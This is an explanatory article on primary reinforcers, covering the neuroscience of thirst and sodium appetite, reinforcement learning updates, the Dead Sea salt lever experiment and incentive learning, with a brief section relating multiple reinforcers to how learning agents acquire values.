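# Multiple primary reinforcers, from salt and water appetite to the goals of learning agents

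## What is a primary reinforcer, and why would it matter that there are many?

A primary reinforcer is an outcome that rewards or punishes an animal without the animal having learned that it is good or bad. Water rewards a thirsty animal, and pain punishes almost any animal at any time. Psychologists and neuroscientists use the idea to explain how learning gets started, since an animal that found nothing good or bad to begin with would have no reason to repeat one action rather than another. There are many primary reinforcers, and a good number work only in certain bodily states.

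A woman spends a day walking alone in the hills. By noon she is thirsty, and stream water tastes better than anything else would. By late afternoon she has sweated out a lot of salt, and the broth in her flask, which seemed far too salty at breakfast, is delicious. At dusk she is cold and wants the stove in the hut. Once she is warm and fed, she notices that she has spoken to nobody since morning, and she wants company. Water, salt, warmth and company each reward her that day, and none can replace another. Drinking more water, for example, would not warm her or make her less lonely.

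### Primary and secondary reinforcers

The formal distinction between primary and secondary reinforcers is whether their effect depends on learning. Westlund (2018), in *Formal Definitions of “Primary” and “Secondary” Reinforcers Promote More Efficient Animal Training*, describes primary reinforcers as independent of any pairing with other reinforcers. A secondary reinforcer starts out neutral and becomes rewarding only because it has come to predict something that was already rewarding. Her standard example is the clicker, a small device that a dog trainer sounds just before giving a treat. After enough pairings, the dog will work for the click.

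You can also tell the two kinds apart by how they lose their power. A dog that has had enough petting is sated and won't work for more for a while. A click never sates the dog as long as food follows, but it loses its power if the trainer keeps clicking without giving food.

Westlund's table of candidate primary reinforcers goes well beyond food and drink to include play for raccoons, petting for dogs, shelter for pythons and, for some fish, the chance to fight. She notes that all of them work only for some animals, some of the time. In one experiment she cites, a raccoon stopped reliably accepting food as a reinforcer, but play still worked.

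"Primary" therefore means unlearned, not "necessary for survival", as people often take it to mean. Westlund complains about dolphin trainers who count fish as primary and all other food as secondary. *Neuronal Reward and Decision Signals* (Schultz, 2015), a review of how single neurons respond to reward, uses the word in another sense, for whatever serves survival and reproduction, and notes that animals have to learn about most such things, including foods. The unlearned sense is the one that matters for the question of how having many reinforcers affects an agent, because that question is about where reward comes from before any learning.

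Company can be a primary reinforcer. *A Multidimensional View on Social and Non-Social Rewards* classifies a mother's closeness, which satisfies an infant's need for touch, as a primary reward, and a thumbs-up on Facebook, like money, as a secondary one. The walker's wish for someone to come in may rest on something as unlearned as her thirst, while a friendly message on her phone would reward her only because of what she has learned about messages.

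Nobody has counted the primary reinforcers, but Rolls (2025), in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, suggests there are on the order of 100, each specified by different genes. The total depends on how finely one divides them. Food might count as one reinforcer, or sweetness, fattiness and saltiness might count as three. Rolls divides them finely because each produces its own kind of feeling, so that missing out on ice cream feels quite unlike missing out on a pleasant touch. He also points to reward-specific satiety. An animal that has had its fill of one food loses interest in that food and turns to something else, which helps it take in a wide range of nutrients. If all reinforcers drew on one general appetite, enough of any one of them should reduce the animal's interest in the rest.

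### Needs, set points and drives

Several of the walker's reinforcers help keep her body in working order. Homeostasis is the process by which a body keeps its internal conditions, such as temperature and the concentration of sodium in the blood, within narrow bounds. The level that the body defends is the set point. A need is the gap between the present level and the set point. If the body defends a core temperature of about 37°C and the walker's has fallen to 36°C, she has a need of about one degree. Drive is the motivation that the need produces. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) describes drive as the link between a need and the behaviour that would meet it, and its formal model computes drive as one number from all the needs together.

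In 1943, the American psychologist Clark Hull proposed a general theory of motivation in which needs produce an unpleasant drive and an outcome is rewarding because it reduces that drive. Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, describes the experiments that turned researchers against the theory in the 1960s. Electrodes in the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain, made rats start eating or drinking, as if their drive had gone up, yet the rats worked to switch the same electrodes on. Mathematical models such as the one in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* still use a modified form of Hull's idea.

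Some rewards have no homeostatic basis. Schultz gives novelty, jokes and poems as examples, and notes that a theory like Hull's does not apply to them. Loneliness is harder to classify. Like a need, it grows with deprivation and is relieved by company, but no blood test measures how far a person is below a set point for company.

### How reward teaches

Reinforcement learning is the study of how an agent can learn what to do from reward. It is a branch of computer science and a leading theory of how animals learn. The agent tries things, receives reward, and learns to do more of whatever brought more reward.

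Rolls uses "reward" to mean anything an animal will work for, so the water itself is a reward. In reinforcement learning, the word means a signal inside the learner that registers how good the present outcome is. If the walker drinks a cup of water at noon and an identical cup an hour later, the second produces a much smaller reward signal because by then she has drunk her fill.

Besides the reward it receives, the agent has a prediction of the reward to come. This learned prediction is a value estimate. When the outcome arrives, the agent compares the two, and the difference between the reward received and the reward expected is the reward prediction error. The simplest learning rule moves the value estimate a fraction of the way towards what actually happened:

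new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (reward received − reward expected)

Suppose a rat expects a reward of 2 from pressing a lever and receives 5. The prediction error is 3. With a learning rate of 0.1, the new estimate is 2 + 0.1 × 3 = 2.3. If the rat receives 5 again, the error is 2.7 and the estimate rises to 2.57. Each step is smaller than the one before, and after twenty such presses the estimate is about 4.6. If the rat had received nothing on the first press, the error would have been −2 and the estimate would have dropped to 1.8. Once the rat predicts the reward exactly, the error is zero and learning stops.

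The same rule accounts for secondary reinforcers. A click that reliably comes before food acquires its own value estimate, and the dog then finds an unexpected click rewarding in itself. *The Dopamine Prediction Error*, a review of this family of models, describes the value a cue acquires as a scalar expectation, meaning a single number. In such a model, the number represents how much reward is coming but not whether it will be food, water or salt.

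Certain neurons in the midbrain release dopamine, a chemical whose textbook role is to send the reward prediction error to the parts of the brain that learn. According to Schultz's (2015) encyclopedia entry *Reward*, these neurons fire faster when a reward is better than predicted, slower when it is worse, and at an unchanged rate when it is fully predicted. *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk* matches this response to the error term in the Rescorla–Wagner model, a classic equation for animal conditioning that has the same form as the update above.

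Recordings match the textbook account on average, but individual neurons vary considerably. In *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal aversion in a reward-context-dependent manner*, the reward was water, and across 37 dopamine neurons the response to unexpected water differed clearly from the response to expected water. *Expectancy-related changes in firing of dopamine neurons depend on hippocampus* reports on 44 neurons in rats. As a group, they fired more after an unexpected reward and less when an expected reward failed to arrive, but only 13 individual neurons showed a statistically significant increase and only 7 a significant decrease. Those tests compared just five early trials with five late ones, so some neurons may have missed significance because there was too little data.

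The update rule doesn't explain why the lever gave a reward of 5. Yoshida and colleagues point out that in standard reinforcement learning, the model's designer decides what is rewarding and how rewarding it is. An animal has no designer, so something in its body and brain must turn a mouthful of water or a warm stove into reward.

### Why salt and water make good test cases

Water and salt let researchers study that conversion with unusual control, because they can produce the need for either one at will and measure it. Withholding water makes a rat thirsty. Drugs that make the body shed sodium give the rat a sodium appetite overnight, the specific urge to take in salt that follows a loss of sodium. Researchers can't produce or measure a lack of company nearly as precisely.

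The needs for water and sodium are also closely related but call for different remedies. Schultz notes that people drink water when the sodium concentration of their blood rises above its set point, and eat salt when their body runs short of sodium. Strong brine would help an animal that is short of sodium but harm one whose blood sodium is already too concentrated. An animal with only a general urge to swallow something would often choose the wrong one.

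Another advantage of salt is that an animal's response to its taste can reverse. Most foods stay at least mildly attractive to an animal that has eaten well. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* describes highly concentrated salt as strongly aversive to an animal in sodium balance and strongly appetitive to one that is depleted. Berridge treats this as an example of alliesthesia, in which bodily state alters how pleasant a sensation is, as when warmth feels better to someone who is cold. A reversal is much better evidence of a specific appetite than an increase. If deprivation merely made rats more active, they would press every lever more often, and an experimenter might mistake restlessness for appetite. But restlessness would not make a rat seek a taste it previously recoiled from.

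Laboratory rats get plenty of salt in their food, so a researcher can be confident that a rat has never been short of sodium before the day of the test. This allows a difficult test of the learning rule. Suppose a rat tastes strong brine ten times after a lever appears, with a reward of −5 each time. Starting from zero and with a learning rate of 0.1, its value estimate for the lever falls to about −3.3. If the rat then loses sodium overnight, the simple rule leaves the estimate at −3.3 until the rat tastes brine again and finds it good. A real rat might be limited in the same way, or its brain might be able to take the new need into account at once. *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, an essay on a forum where many AI alignment researchers write, uses this case to test a model of how the brain makes decisions.

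### From many reinforcers to many values

Primary reinforcers also matter to researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend, because they too train learners with rewards and want to know what goals those learners will end up with. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* presents one influential picture, from the researcher Steven Byrnes, in which the brain has two subsystems. The learning subsystem starts out like an untrained neural network. The steering subsystem is mostly innate and supplies the reward signals, which determine what the learning subsystem has to learn.

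If the steering system rewards many different things, the resulting agent might care about many different things. An agent's values, as the term is used here, are what it cares about and acts for, such as friendship. They are distinct from value estimates, which are only predictions of reward. If an observer could describe an agent's choices, taken together, as maximising a single quantity, that quantity is the agent's objective, whether or not the agent has it in mind.

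1. Reward comes from many primary reinforcers.
2. Reinforcement shapes what an agent comes to care about.
3. So the agent acquires several values, and these can conflict.
4. So the agent does not optimise one objective.

Shard theory, developed by Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, expands on the middle of the argument. It proposes that reinforcement builds up many separate influences on decisions, each active in its own contexts. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, gives the example of a person who sees a friend smile. The smile is rewarding, and the reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as the decision to spend time with the friend. This creates a lasting influence on later choices about friends.

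Any of the four steps could fail while the others held. The claim that reward comes from many primary reinforcers would be wrong if everything on Westlund's list were rewarding only because it did one thing, which Hull thought was reducing drive. The claim could also be true but matter little. A brain might detect water, salt and company through separate senses but combine them into one signal before learning, leaving the learner with no record of which need the reward had served.

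The second step depends on what reinforcement changes. A rat that learns to press a lever for water has gained a skill, but it may not care about anything new. If all learning from reward were like this, reinforcement would make an agent better at getting what it values without changing what it values. Even if reinforcement does shape values, many reinforcers might produce only one value. An agent could come to care about feeling well, for example, and treat water, warmth and company as ways to feel well.

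Conflicting values do not by themselves rule out a single objective. A household on a fixed income wants both heating and food, which compete for the same money. If it trades one against the other at consistent rates, an economist can describe everything it buys as maximising one quantity. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes the general view behind this, that human behaviour approximately maximises the satisfaction of preferences, and that a single utility function can represent those preferences. *Shard Theory*, an overview of Pope and Turner's proposal, objects that maximisation alone leaves a number of facts about human psychology unexplained. Someone could accept that thirst, cold and loneliness each teach the walker something different, and that she cares about water, warmth and her friends for their own sakes, and still maintain that her choices over the whole day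 maximise one thing.

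## How does the body tell a shortage of water from a shortage of salt?

Water and salt count as separate sources of reward only if the body detects each shortage separately and responds to each with its own behaviour. Evidence that it does dates from the 1930s, when Curt Richter removed rats' adrenal glands and found that the rats began to take in far more salt. The adrenal glands produce aldosterone, a hormone that makes the kidneys retain sodium. Without it, rats continually lose sodium in their urine, and Richter's rats stayed alive by drinking salt to replace what they lost. *Signal Transduction of Mineralocorticoid and Angiotensin II Receptors in the Central Control* (Iovino, Messana and colleagues, 2021) reports that they died five days after their supply of salt stopped.

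### Two ways to run short of fluid

About two-thirds of the body's water lies inside cells and one-third outside them, in the blood and the fluid around the cells. Most of the sodium stays outside. Water crosses cell membranes until the total concentration of dissolved particles is the same on both sides, so losing water changes the amount of fluid inside and outside the cells differently from losing salty fluid.

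A person with 42 litres of body water might have 28 inside the cells and 14 outside, at a concentration of 290 milliosmoles per kilogram (a measure of dissolved particles). If she loses 1.5 litres of pure water, the concentration rises to about 301, but the fluid outside her cells shrinks by only half a litre because the other litre comes from inside them. If she instead loses 1.5 litres of fluid as salty as blood, as can happen with diarrhoea, the concentration stays at 290, but the whole loss comes from the fluid outside the cells, which shrinks by 11%. Drinking 1.5 litres of plain water won't correct this, because most of it moves into the cells. The concentration falls to about 280 and the fluid outside is still a litre short, so she also needs salt to keep the water outside the cells.

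The body can monitor two quantities, concentration and volume. When concentration is high, the body needs water. When volume is low, it usually needs both water and salt. Low sodium in the blood isn't necessary for sodium appetite. Rats without adrenal glands tend to have low blood sodium, which experimenters can prevent by withholding water. Iovino and colleagues report that the rats' extra appetite for salt is just as large when their blood sodium is kept from falling this way.

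Thirst also develops faster than salt appetite. *Hyponatremia in the intensive care unit*, a clinical review, reports that a rise in concentration of 5 to 10 milliosmoles, or roughly 2 to 3.5%, causes thirst, which follows within an hour or two. An increased appetite for salt may take days to appear.

### From the blood to thirst

A barrier of tightly joined cells keeps many substances in the blood out of most of the brain. Two small regions near the front of the brain lack this barrier, the subfornical organ (SFO) and the organum vasculosum of the lamina terminalis (OVLT). *The organum vasculosum of the lamina terminalis and subfornical organ* (Wang, Lv and colleagues, 2023) describes how these regions detect a rise in sodium or in overall concentration. Their ion channels respond to the change, including one called Nax in the glial cells that surround the neurons. The signal then travels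 to the insular and cingulate cortex to produce thirst.

Szczepanska-Sadowska (2025), in *Neurochemical Aspects of the Role of Thirst in Body Fluid Homeostasis*, reports that damage to either region leaves an animal with too little thirst. *Advances in the regulation of bone metabolism by central nuclei* reports that activating the SFO's excitatory neurons makes an animal drink, while activating its inhibitory neurons suppresses drinking.

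The brain detects a fall in blood volume by another route. Stretch sensors in the heart and large arteries fire less when there is less blood to stretch them, and nerves carry that change to the nucleus of the solitary tract, a brainstem region that receives signals from the internal organs. A loss of about 3% of the blood plasma is enough to start an animal drinking. The kidneys also release the enzyme renin, which starts a chain of reactions that produces the hormone angiotensin II. This hormone acts on the SFO and OVLT and strongly stimulates thirst.

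However, the body can't use angiotensin II alone to tell the two shortages apart. *Brain sodium sensing for regulation of thirst, salt appetite, and blood pressure* describes an experiment in which mice lost water, sodium or both, and the hormone rose to similar levels in all three groups. The body can detect a water shortage with its concentration sensors, and it relies heavily on aldosterone to detect a salt shortage.

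### From aldosterone to sodium appetite

Aldosterone reaches the brain less easily than it reaches the kidneys. Gasparini, Peltekian and colleagues (2024), in *Aldosterone-induced salt appetite requires HSD2 neurons*, propose that the body therefore conserves sodium before it seeks more. A mild rise in the hormone is enough to make the kidneys save sodium, but only a large and lasting rise, well above 100 nanograms per decilitre of blood, gets enough of it into the brain to make the animal seek salt. This would help to explain why sodium appetite is slow to appear.

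The neurons that respond sit in the nucleus of the solitary tract and take their name from an enzyme, HSD2. The receptor for aldosterone also binds cortisol and related hormones, and cortisol circulates at about a hundred times the concentration. HSD2 breaks these hormones down inside the cell, which leaves some of the receptors free for aldosterone. A mouse has only about 239 HSD2 neurons among some 71 million neurons in its brain. (The same study found similar cells in human tissue.)

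Gasparini and colleagues switched the neurons on by using a virus to give them an artificial receptor and then infusing the drug that activates it. The mice could drink water or a 3% salt solution, which is nearly as salty as the sea. Mice with the receptor drank more of the salt solution than control mice given the same drug (P = 0.03). Water intake did not differ between the two groups (P = 0.77).

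The team next infused aldosterone into the fourth ventricle, a fluid-filled space close to the HSD2 neurons. At 5 to 10 nanograms an hour, the mice drank more and more of the salt solution over about a week. No dose had a significant effect on water intake. Infusing 10 nanograms an hour into a ventricle further forward in the brain had no effect, which suggests that the hormone acts in the hindbrain. Because an unnaturally large dose might have created an appetite that ordinary mice never have, the researchers measured the hormone in the fluid around the brain. They found 34 to 47 nanograms per decilitre in mice given 5 nanograms an hour, compared with 19 to 47 in mice that had gone without dietary sodium for six days.

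The researchers then destroyed the HSD2 neurons, using a virus to deliver a gene for a fragment of diphtheria toxin that only those neurons could switch on. They gave aldosterone, either into the brain or under the skin, to 31 mice of the strain in which the toxin works and 16 littermates in which it does not. The littermates drank the salt solution avidly, while the mice that had lost most of their HSD2 neurons drank little or none. One mouse kept more than half of its HSD2 neurons, and it drank as much salt as the littermates.

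Aldosterone given under the skin also made the mice thirsty, which the researchers had not expected. Killing the HSD2 neurons eliminated the salt appetite but not the thirst. In another group, destroying a larger set of neighbouring neurons reduced neither salt nor water intake, so general damage to the area is unlikely to explain the lost salt appetite.

This is very clean evidence for a separate appetite, though all the mice were male and the ablation experiment tested only the appetite that aldosterone produces. Richter's rats had no aldosterone and still sought salt. Giving such rats aldosterone reduces their salt intake, presumably because their kidneys stop wasting sodium. Something else must therefore also produce sodium appetite. Angiotensin II is the obvious candidate, since infusing it into the brain makes animals take in salt as well as water.

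### Wanting salt and tolerating it

HSD2 neurons send signals to the pre-locus coeruleus, a small area further up the brainstem. Lee, Augustine and colleagues (2019), in *Chemosensory modulation of neural circuits for sodium appetite*, studied neurons there that produce prodynorphin (Pdyn), a precursor of one of the brain's own opioids. Loss of sodium activated the area, but water deprivation did not. Of 38 Pdyn neurons recorded in brain slices, 23 received direct excitatory input from HSD2 neurons.

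Lee and colleagues made the Pdyn neurons sensitive to light, then switched them on with light in mice that had no need for salt. The mice drank a strong salt solution, about as concentrated as the one in the aldosterone study, and licked a piece of rock salt. They did not drink water in the same way. Inhibiting the neurons made sodium-depleted mice consume less salt.

The mice also disliked having these neurons active. They avoided the half of a chamber where the light came on, and they learned to press a lever that paused the stimulation for 20 seconds. Hull's theory predicts this, but the older experiments with hypothalamic electrodes had the opposite result. Sodium appetite may fit Hull's account better than hunger does, or the old electrodes may have stimulated a mixture of cells that researchers can now separate with a light-sensitive protein.

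Tasting sodium quietens the Pdyn neurons almost at once, and one second of licking it suppressed them for several minutes. Neither water nor potassium chloride had this effect, and a drug that blocks the taste receptor for sodium abolished the response. Salt solution pumped into the stomach did not reduce the mice's appetite for salt until much later. By contrast, water pumped into the stomachs of thirsty mice soon reduced their drinking. From results like these, Augustine, Lee and Oka (2020) argue in *Neural Control and Modulation of Thirst, Sodium Appetite, and Hunger* that the circuits for water, sodium and food each have their own way of starting and stopping.

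Strong salt tastes bad, which is a second problem for an animal short of sodium. Nakajima (2024), in *Recent advances in the characterization of genetically defined neurons*, reports that mice normally like salt solutions weaker than about 0.6% and reject those stronger than about 1.8%, because strong salt also stimulates the taste cells for bitterness. A sodium-depleted mouse might therefore drink strong salt solutions because it wants sodium more, because it minds the bitterness less, or both.

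Zhang (2026), in *Neural Circuits Underlying Salt-Taste Valence*, distinguished sodium appetite from thirst by adding bitter quinine or potassium chloride to weak salt solutions. Sodium-depleted mice drank the mixtures, and thirsty mice refused them. Mice whose Pdyn neurons were active drank both weak and strong plain salt solutions but also refused the mixtures, so they wanted sodium but were no more tolerant of the added tastes.

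The tolerance came from the SFO. Zhang compared gene activity in several thousand SFO neurons from sodium-depleted and well-supplied mice, and found that depletion activated one of five types of excitatory neuron, marked by a receptor called Ptger3. Stimulating these neurons did not make mice drink, but mice that were already thirsty then accepted strong salt and bitter solutions. They did not become more tolerant of capsaicin, heat or pain. When Zhang inhibited the Ptger3 neurons in sodium-depleted mice, the mice stopped accepting salt spoiled with quinine or potassium chloride.

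Neither group of neurons seems to drive the other. Zhang found almost no axons running between them, and stimulating one did not activate the other. Sodium depletion still activated each group after Zhang destroyed the other, although this test used only two to four mice per group. The appetite for salt therefore has at least two parts, and only one of them is specific to sodium.

### Parallel channels through the brainstem

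Besides handling salt, the nucleus of the solitary tract helps to control breathing, blood pressure, digestion and appetite, and its cell types lie mixed together. If they all sent signals to the same places, the separation at the sensors might be lost one step later.

Gasparini, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Molecular Ontology Predicts Output Connections From the Nucleus of the Solitary Tract*, traced where the signals go. In 30 mice, they labelled specific types of neuron with a fluorescent protein that gathers at axon endings, then scored how densely those endings filled each brain region. The five excitatory types they compared, including the HSD2 neurons, shared some targets, but no two had the same overall pattern.

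HSD2 neurons had one of the narrowest patterns, with axons ending mainly in three small areas, including the pre-locus coeruleus. They are the only known cell type in the nucleus whose axons avoid the ventrolateral medulla, a region involved in breathing and blood pressure. This fits earlier findings that stimulating HSD2 neurons changes neither breathing nor blood pressure. Location can't explain the pattern, because another cell type in almost the same part of the nucleus sends its axons to largely different places. The researchers conclude that monitoring so many bodily functions requires a "parallel architecture", in which different cells carry different signals to different destinations.

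Tracing of this kind shows where axons end but not what they do there. It also showed that several other cell types in the nucleus send axons to the area around the pre-locus coeruleus, and some of these cells lie in regions that become active when an animal has taken in salt. In salt-hungry rats that drink a lot of saline, the area stays active after the HSD2 neurons have gone quiet. Gasparini and colleagues suggest that it may have a general role in mood or arousal instead of controlling one behaviour. This is hard to reconcile with the results of Lee and colleagues, whose Pdyn neurons fell silent at the first taste of sodium and drove an appetite only for sodium. The area contains more than one type of neuron, so the two groups may be describing different cells.

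### Where thirst and sodium appetite overlap

Angiotensin II is the clearest overlap because it promotes appetite for both water and salt, but these effects can be separated. Iovino and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers gave animals angiotensin II together with a drug that blocked one of the pathways it triggers inside cells. Blocking the enzyme protein kinase C suppressed the extra water intake but not the extra salt intake. Blocking the MAPK pathway reduced salt intake and had only a weak effect on water intake.

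The SFO also serves both needs. Although it is best known for its role in thirst, damaging it lowers salt intake, according to *Sodium Intake and Disease*. The likely reason, given Zhang's results, is that a lesion would destroy both the neurons that drive drinking and the neighboring Ptger3 neurons, which make strong salt acceptable. The Ptger3 neurons also become active when an animal has lost water and salt together, but not when its blood has only become too concentrated. For the OVLT, Szczepanska-Sadowska cites recordings from rats in which 64% of individual neurons responded to both concentrated salt and angiotensin II. The firing of such a neuron could signal a need to drink, but would not by itself show whether the cause was high concentration or low volume.

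Even aldosterone, the most specific signal for salt, causes thirst when it circulates in the body. The thirst appeared at lower doses than the salt appetite did. Gasparini and colleagues ruled out high blood sodium, high blood sugar and excessive urination as causes, but they don't know how aldosterone produces the thirst.

Finally, meeting one need changes the other. An animal that has lost blood volume drinks water first, and takes salt only after drinking a good deal. Iovino and colleagues suggest that the water dilutes the blood, which removes a signal that inhibits sodium appetite. The hormone oxytocin may be part of that signal, since mice without the gene for it took in three times as much salt as normal mice after losing blood volume. The salt then makes the blood more concentrated again, so the animal becomes thirsty and goes back to the water.

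## Can a need never felt before change what an animal wants?

An animal looking for salt usually has to act before it tastes any. It relies on a place, smell or sound it learned about earlier, perhaps when it had no need for salt. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) tested an extreme case, in which rats that had learned to avoid a cue for salt then needed salt for what was meant to be the first time in their lives.

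### The Dead Sea salt experiment

The researchers used a 9% salt solution, about three times as salty as seawater. Rats won't normally drink anything so salty, so the researchers squirted it into the mouths of 12 female rats through an implanted tube. Before each squirt, a metal lever came out of the wall and a sound played for eight seconds. Pressing the lever did nothing. A different lever and sound came before a squirt of sugar solution, and a third lever was followed by neither solution.

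The rats soon learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever. They turned away from the salt lever and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall while it was extended. After at least 50 pairings, the researchers injected the rats one night with furosemide, a diuretic, and deoxycorticosterone, a hormone that acts like aldosterone. By the next day the rats had a strong sodium appetite, but they had not yet tasted salt in that state.

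The researchers then presented the levers alone, with no salt or sugar. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats went straight to it and within seconds were sniffing, grasping and nibbling it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. One rat went to the slot before the lever came out. In over 80% of the rats, the lever also set off the tongue movements and paw licking that rats show when something tastes good.

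The rats approached the sugar lever as much after the injections as before, and they still ignored the lever that predicted nothing. The injections had therefore not simply made them more active or more attracted to levers in general.

Later that day, salt again followed the salt lever, and the rats now responded to the taste with pleasure. Tasting the salt did not make the lever more attractive, so the whole change had come before they tasted anything. That night they drank 20.67 ml of a 3% salt solution, compared with 2.67 ml in their normal state, which confirmed that the injections had produced a real appetite.

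In a separate group of 21 rats, the researchers measured Fos, a protein that builds up in recently active neurons. Fos rose sharply in the ventral tegmental area, a midbrain region that contains dopamine neurons, when sodium-depleted rats saw the salt lever. Depletion without the lever produced no significant rise there.

Five days after the test, with their sodium restored, the rats saw the levers alone again. The salt lever attracted them much less, and they partly returned to avoiding it. This is weaker evidence than the original reversal because, although they had not tasted the 9% solution again, they had been drinking the more dilute one while their appetite faded and may have learned from that. The taste of salt itself can also lose its appeal quickly. Bazzino, Russchen and colleagues (2026), in *Rapidly decreasing phasic dopamine responses precede a hedonic switch*, infused salt into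 the mouths of depleted rats. In those that received enough to satisfy their appetite, the eager behaviour stopped abruptly within the session.

Twelve rats is a small sample, but each rat was compared with itself, and essentially all of them reversed their response to the lever. A more serious weakness is that no lever predicted a different unpleasant taste, such as quinine. Sodium depletion makes mice more tolerant of bitterness as well as of strong salt, so the rats might have become less wary of any lever that predicted an unpleasant taste. That could explain why they stopped backing away from the salt lever, but hardly why they ran up to it and gnawed it.

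### Why stored reward predicts avoidance

The simple learning rule predicts that the rats should have kept avoiding the lever, because a change in the body does not alter a stored value estimate. With a reward of −5 for each squirt and a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate is about −4.97 after fifty pairings and is still the same the morning after the injections.

Showing the lever without salt wouldn't make it attractive either. Each time, the rat receives a reward of 0, which is better than it expected, so the estimate rises a little. After ten such trials it would be about −1.7. It can approach zero but not rise above it, so the rat could at best become indifferent. To become attracted, the rat would have to taste the salt and find it good. If the reward were now +5, the estimate would first become positive after the seventh taste, whereas the real rats approached the lever before the first.

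The learner could keep a separate value estimate for each combination of lever and bodily state. But a rat that has never been short of sodium has no experience on which to base the estimate for that state. Starting the estimate at zero or copying it from the rat's normal state would not make the rat run to the lever. Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, make the same point about model-free learners in general, which store value estimates without storing what leads to what. A model-based learner does store what leads to what, and it works out a cue's value from the outcome it expects.

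To behave as the rats did, a learner must remember that the lever leads to saltiness in particular, and judge saltiness by the body's current state. An estimate of −4.97 means only that something bad is coming. If the rats' brains had merged every kind of reward into one signal before learning, and kept nothing else, the salt lever would have meant the same to them as a lever that predicted an equally unpleasant electric shock.

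### When rats have to find out for themselves

Rats do not always take a new need into account. *Incentive learning and the motivational control of instrumental performance by thirst* (Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson, 1992) describes experiments by Dickinson and Dawson in which hungry rats learned two actions, pressing a lever and pulling a chain. One action produced sugar water and the other produced food pellets. The researchers then made the rats thirsty instead of hungry and tested them without giving any rewards. Sugar water is much more useful to a thirsty rat than dry pellets, but the rats did not favour the action that had earned it unless they had previously consumed both rewards while thirsty. They had to learn from experience how good sugar water is to a thirsty animal. Dickinson and Dawson named this process incentive learning.

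Lopez and colleagues asked whether rats also need experience to learn that a drink is worth less when they are not thirsty. They used 32 rats in two versions of the experiment, which differed only in the sweet drink used as the reward. For six days the rats alternated between being thirsty and having unlimited water. Half tasted the drink only on thirsty days, and half only on days with unlimited water. All of them then learned to press a lever for the drink while thirsty. Before the final test, half the rats in each group again had unlimited water.

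| State in which the rats first tasted the drink | State at the test | Presses, as a share of the last training session |
|---|---|---|
| Not thirsty | Not thirsty | 40% |
| Thirsty | Not thirsty | 107% |
| Not thirsty | Thirsty | 66% |
| Thirsty | Thirsty | 53% |

Free water reduced lever pressing only in rats that had already tasted the drink when not thirsty. Rats with free water that had only tasted the drink while thirsty pressed at least as much as rats that were still thirsty. When the lever began to deliver the drink again, both groups with free water pressed less, relative to their rates in training, than the thirsty groups did. The drink was therefore worth less to both groups, but the rats that had only tasted it while thirsty had to taste it without thirst before they pressed less.

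In a further experiment with 36 rats, the lever earned one drink and the chain another. Each rat had tasted one of the drinks while thirsty and the other while not thirsty. When they were no longer thirsty, the rats cut back on the action that had earned the drink they had tasted while not thirsty, so they evidently knew which action produced which drink. Some rats in the earlier experiment lacked a different kind of knowledge, namely how much the drink was worth in their new state.

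Many of these chambers had a flap over the food tray, which the rat had to push open after pressing the lever. In a 1992 study, Bernard Balleine noticed that changes in hunger affected the two actions differently. According to a later description quoted in *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, rats trained hungry and tested full kept pressing the lever but did not go to the food tray. Rats trained full and tested hungry pressed slowly but went to the tray often. Opening the flap changed with hunger immediately, without incentive learning, while pressing the lever did not.

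The smell of food at the flap might have caused the difference. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes an earlier study that used another action in place of the flap. Rats had to pull a chain and then press a lever, or the reverse, to earn a food pellet. When full, they performed the second action less but the first just as much. The first action declined only if they had previously tasted the pellets while full.

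Balleine and his co-authors then obtained the same pattern by making sugar water unpleasant. They trained 16 thirsty rats on the two-action sequence and let them earn sugar water in a single session. They then injected the rats with lithium chloride, which causes sickness. Eight rats were injected immediately and eight six hours later, too late to connect the sickness with the sugar. In a test the next day, the rats injected immediately performed the second action less than the others did, but the first action no less. In another experiment, letting rats taste the sugar again reduced the first action but not the second.

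Even lever pressing can respond to a new bodily state without incentive learning. When researchers removed the flap, leaving the rat one fewer step between lever and food, changes in hunger affected lever pressing directly. The number of steps to the reward therefore seems to matter more than which action the rat performs.

### Explanations of instant revaluation

Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, had already proposed a formula for such sudden changes. They based it partly on recordings from the ventral pallidum, a region that helps turn reward signals into motivation. In their experiment, one tone predicted strong salt and another predicted sugar. After the rats were depleted of sodium, neurons in this region responded as strongly to the salt tone as to the sugar tone, before the rats had tasted salt again.

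The formula separates what an animal has learned about a cue from how strongly the cue attracts it at a given moment, which Zhang and colleagues call "wanting". In the version they apply to salt:

wanting = remembered reward + log κ + γ × value estimate for what comes next

The factor κ (kappa) represents how the animal's bodily state has changed since training, and γ reduces the weight of later rewards. If the state is unchanged, κ is 1, its logarithm is zero, and wanting equals the learned value. A new appetite increases κ. In the simulation, the salt cue has a learned value of about −1.3. When κ is 5, adding its logarithm, about 1.6, raises wanting to about +0.3, and the cue becomes attractive.

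Zhang and colleagues also have a version that multiplies the remembered reward by κ, which works well when a need makes a good thing better. But multiplying −1.3 by 5 gives −6.5, which would make the salt lever even more repulsive. A negative κ would reverse the sign, but it would also reverse the order of preference. With a κ of −1, three tastes worth −1, −2 and −3 would become worth 1, 2 and 3, making the nastiest the best. Adding 4 to each original value instead gives 3, 2 and 1, which keeps their order.

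Dayan and Berridge criticise the formula, which Berridge helped to devise, for describing the change in behaviour without explaining how the brain produces it. An appetite for salt should change only the value of cues for salt, so the brain must know that a lever predicts salt before it can apply the right κ. The stored value alone doesn't contain that information, but a learner that keeps a separate value estimate for each kind of reward and weights them by present need, as in *Reward Bases*, would have it. The formula also sets no limit on κ, and a large enough κ would reverse any aversion.

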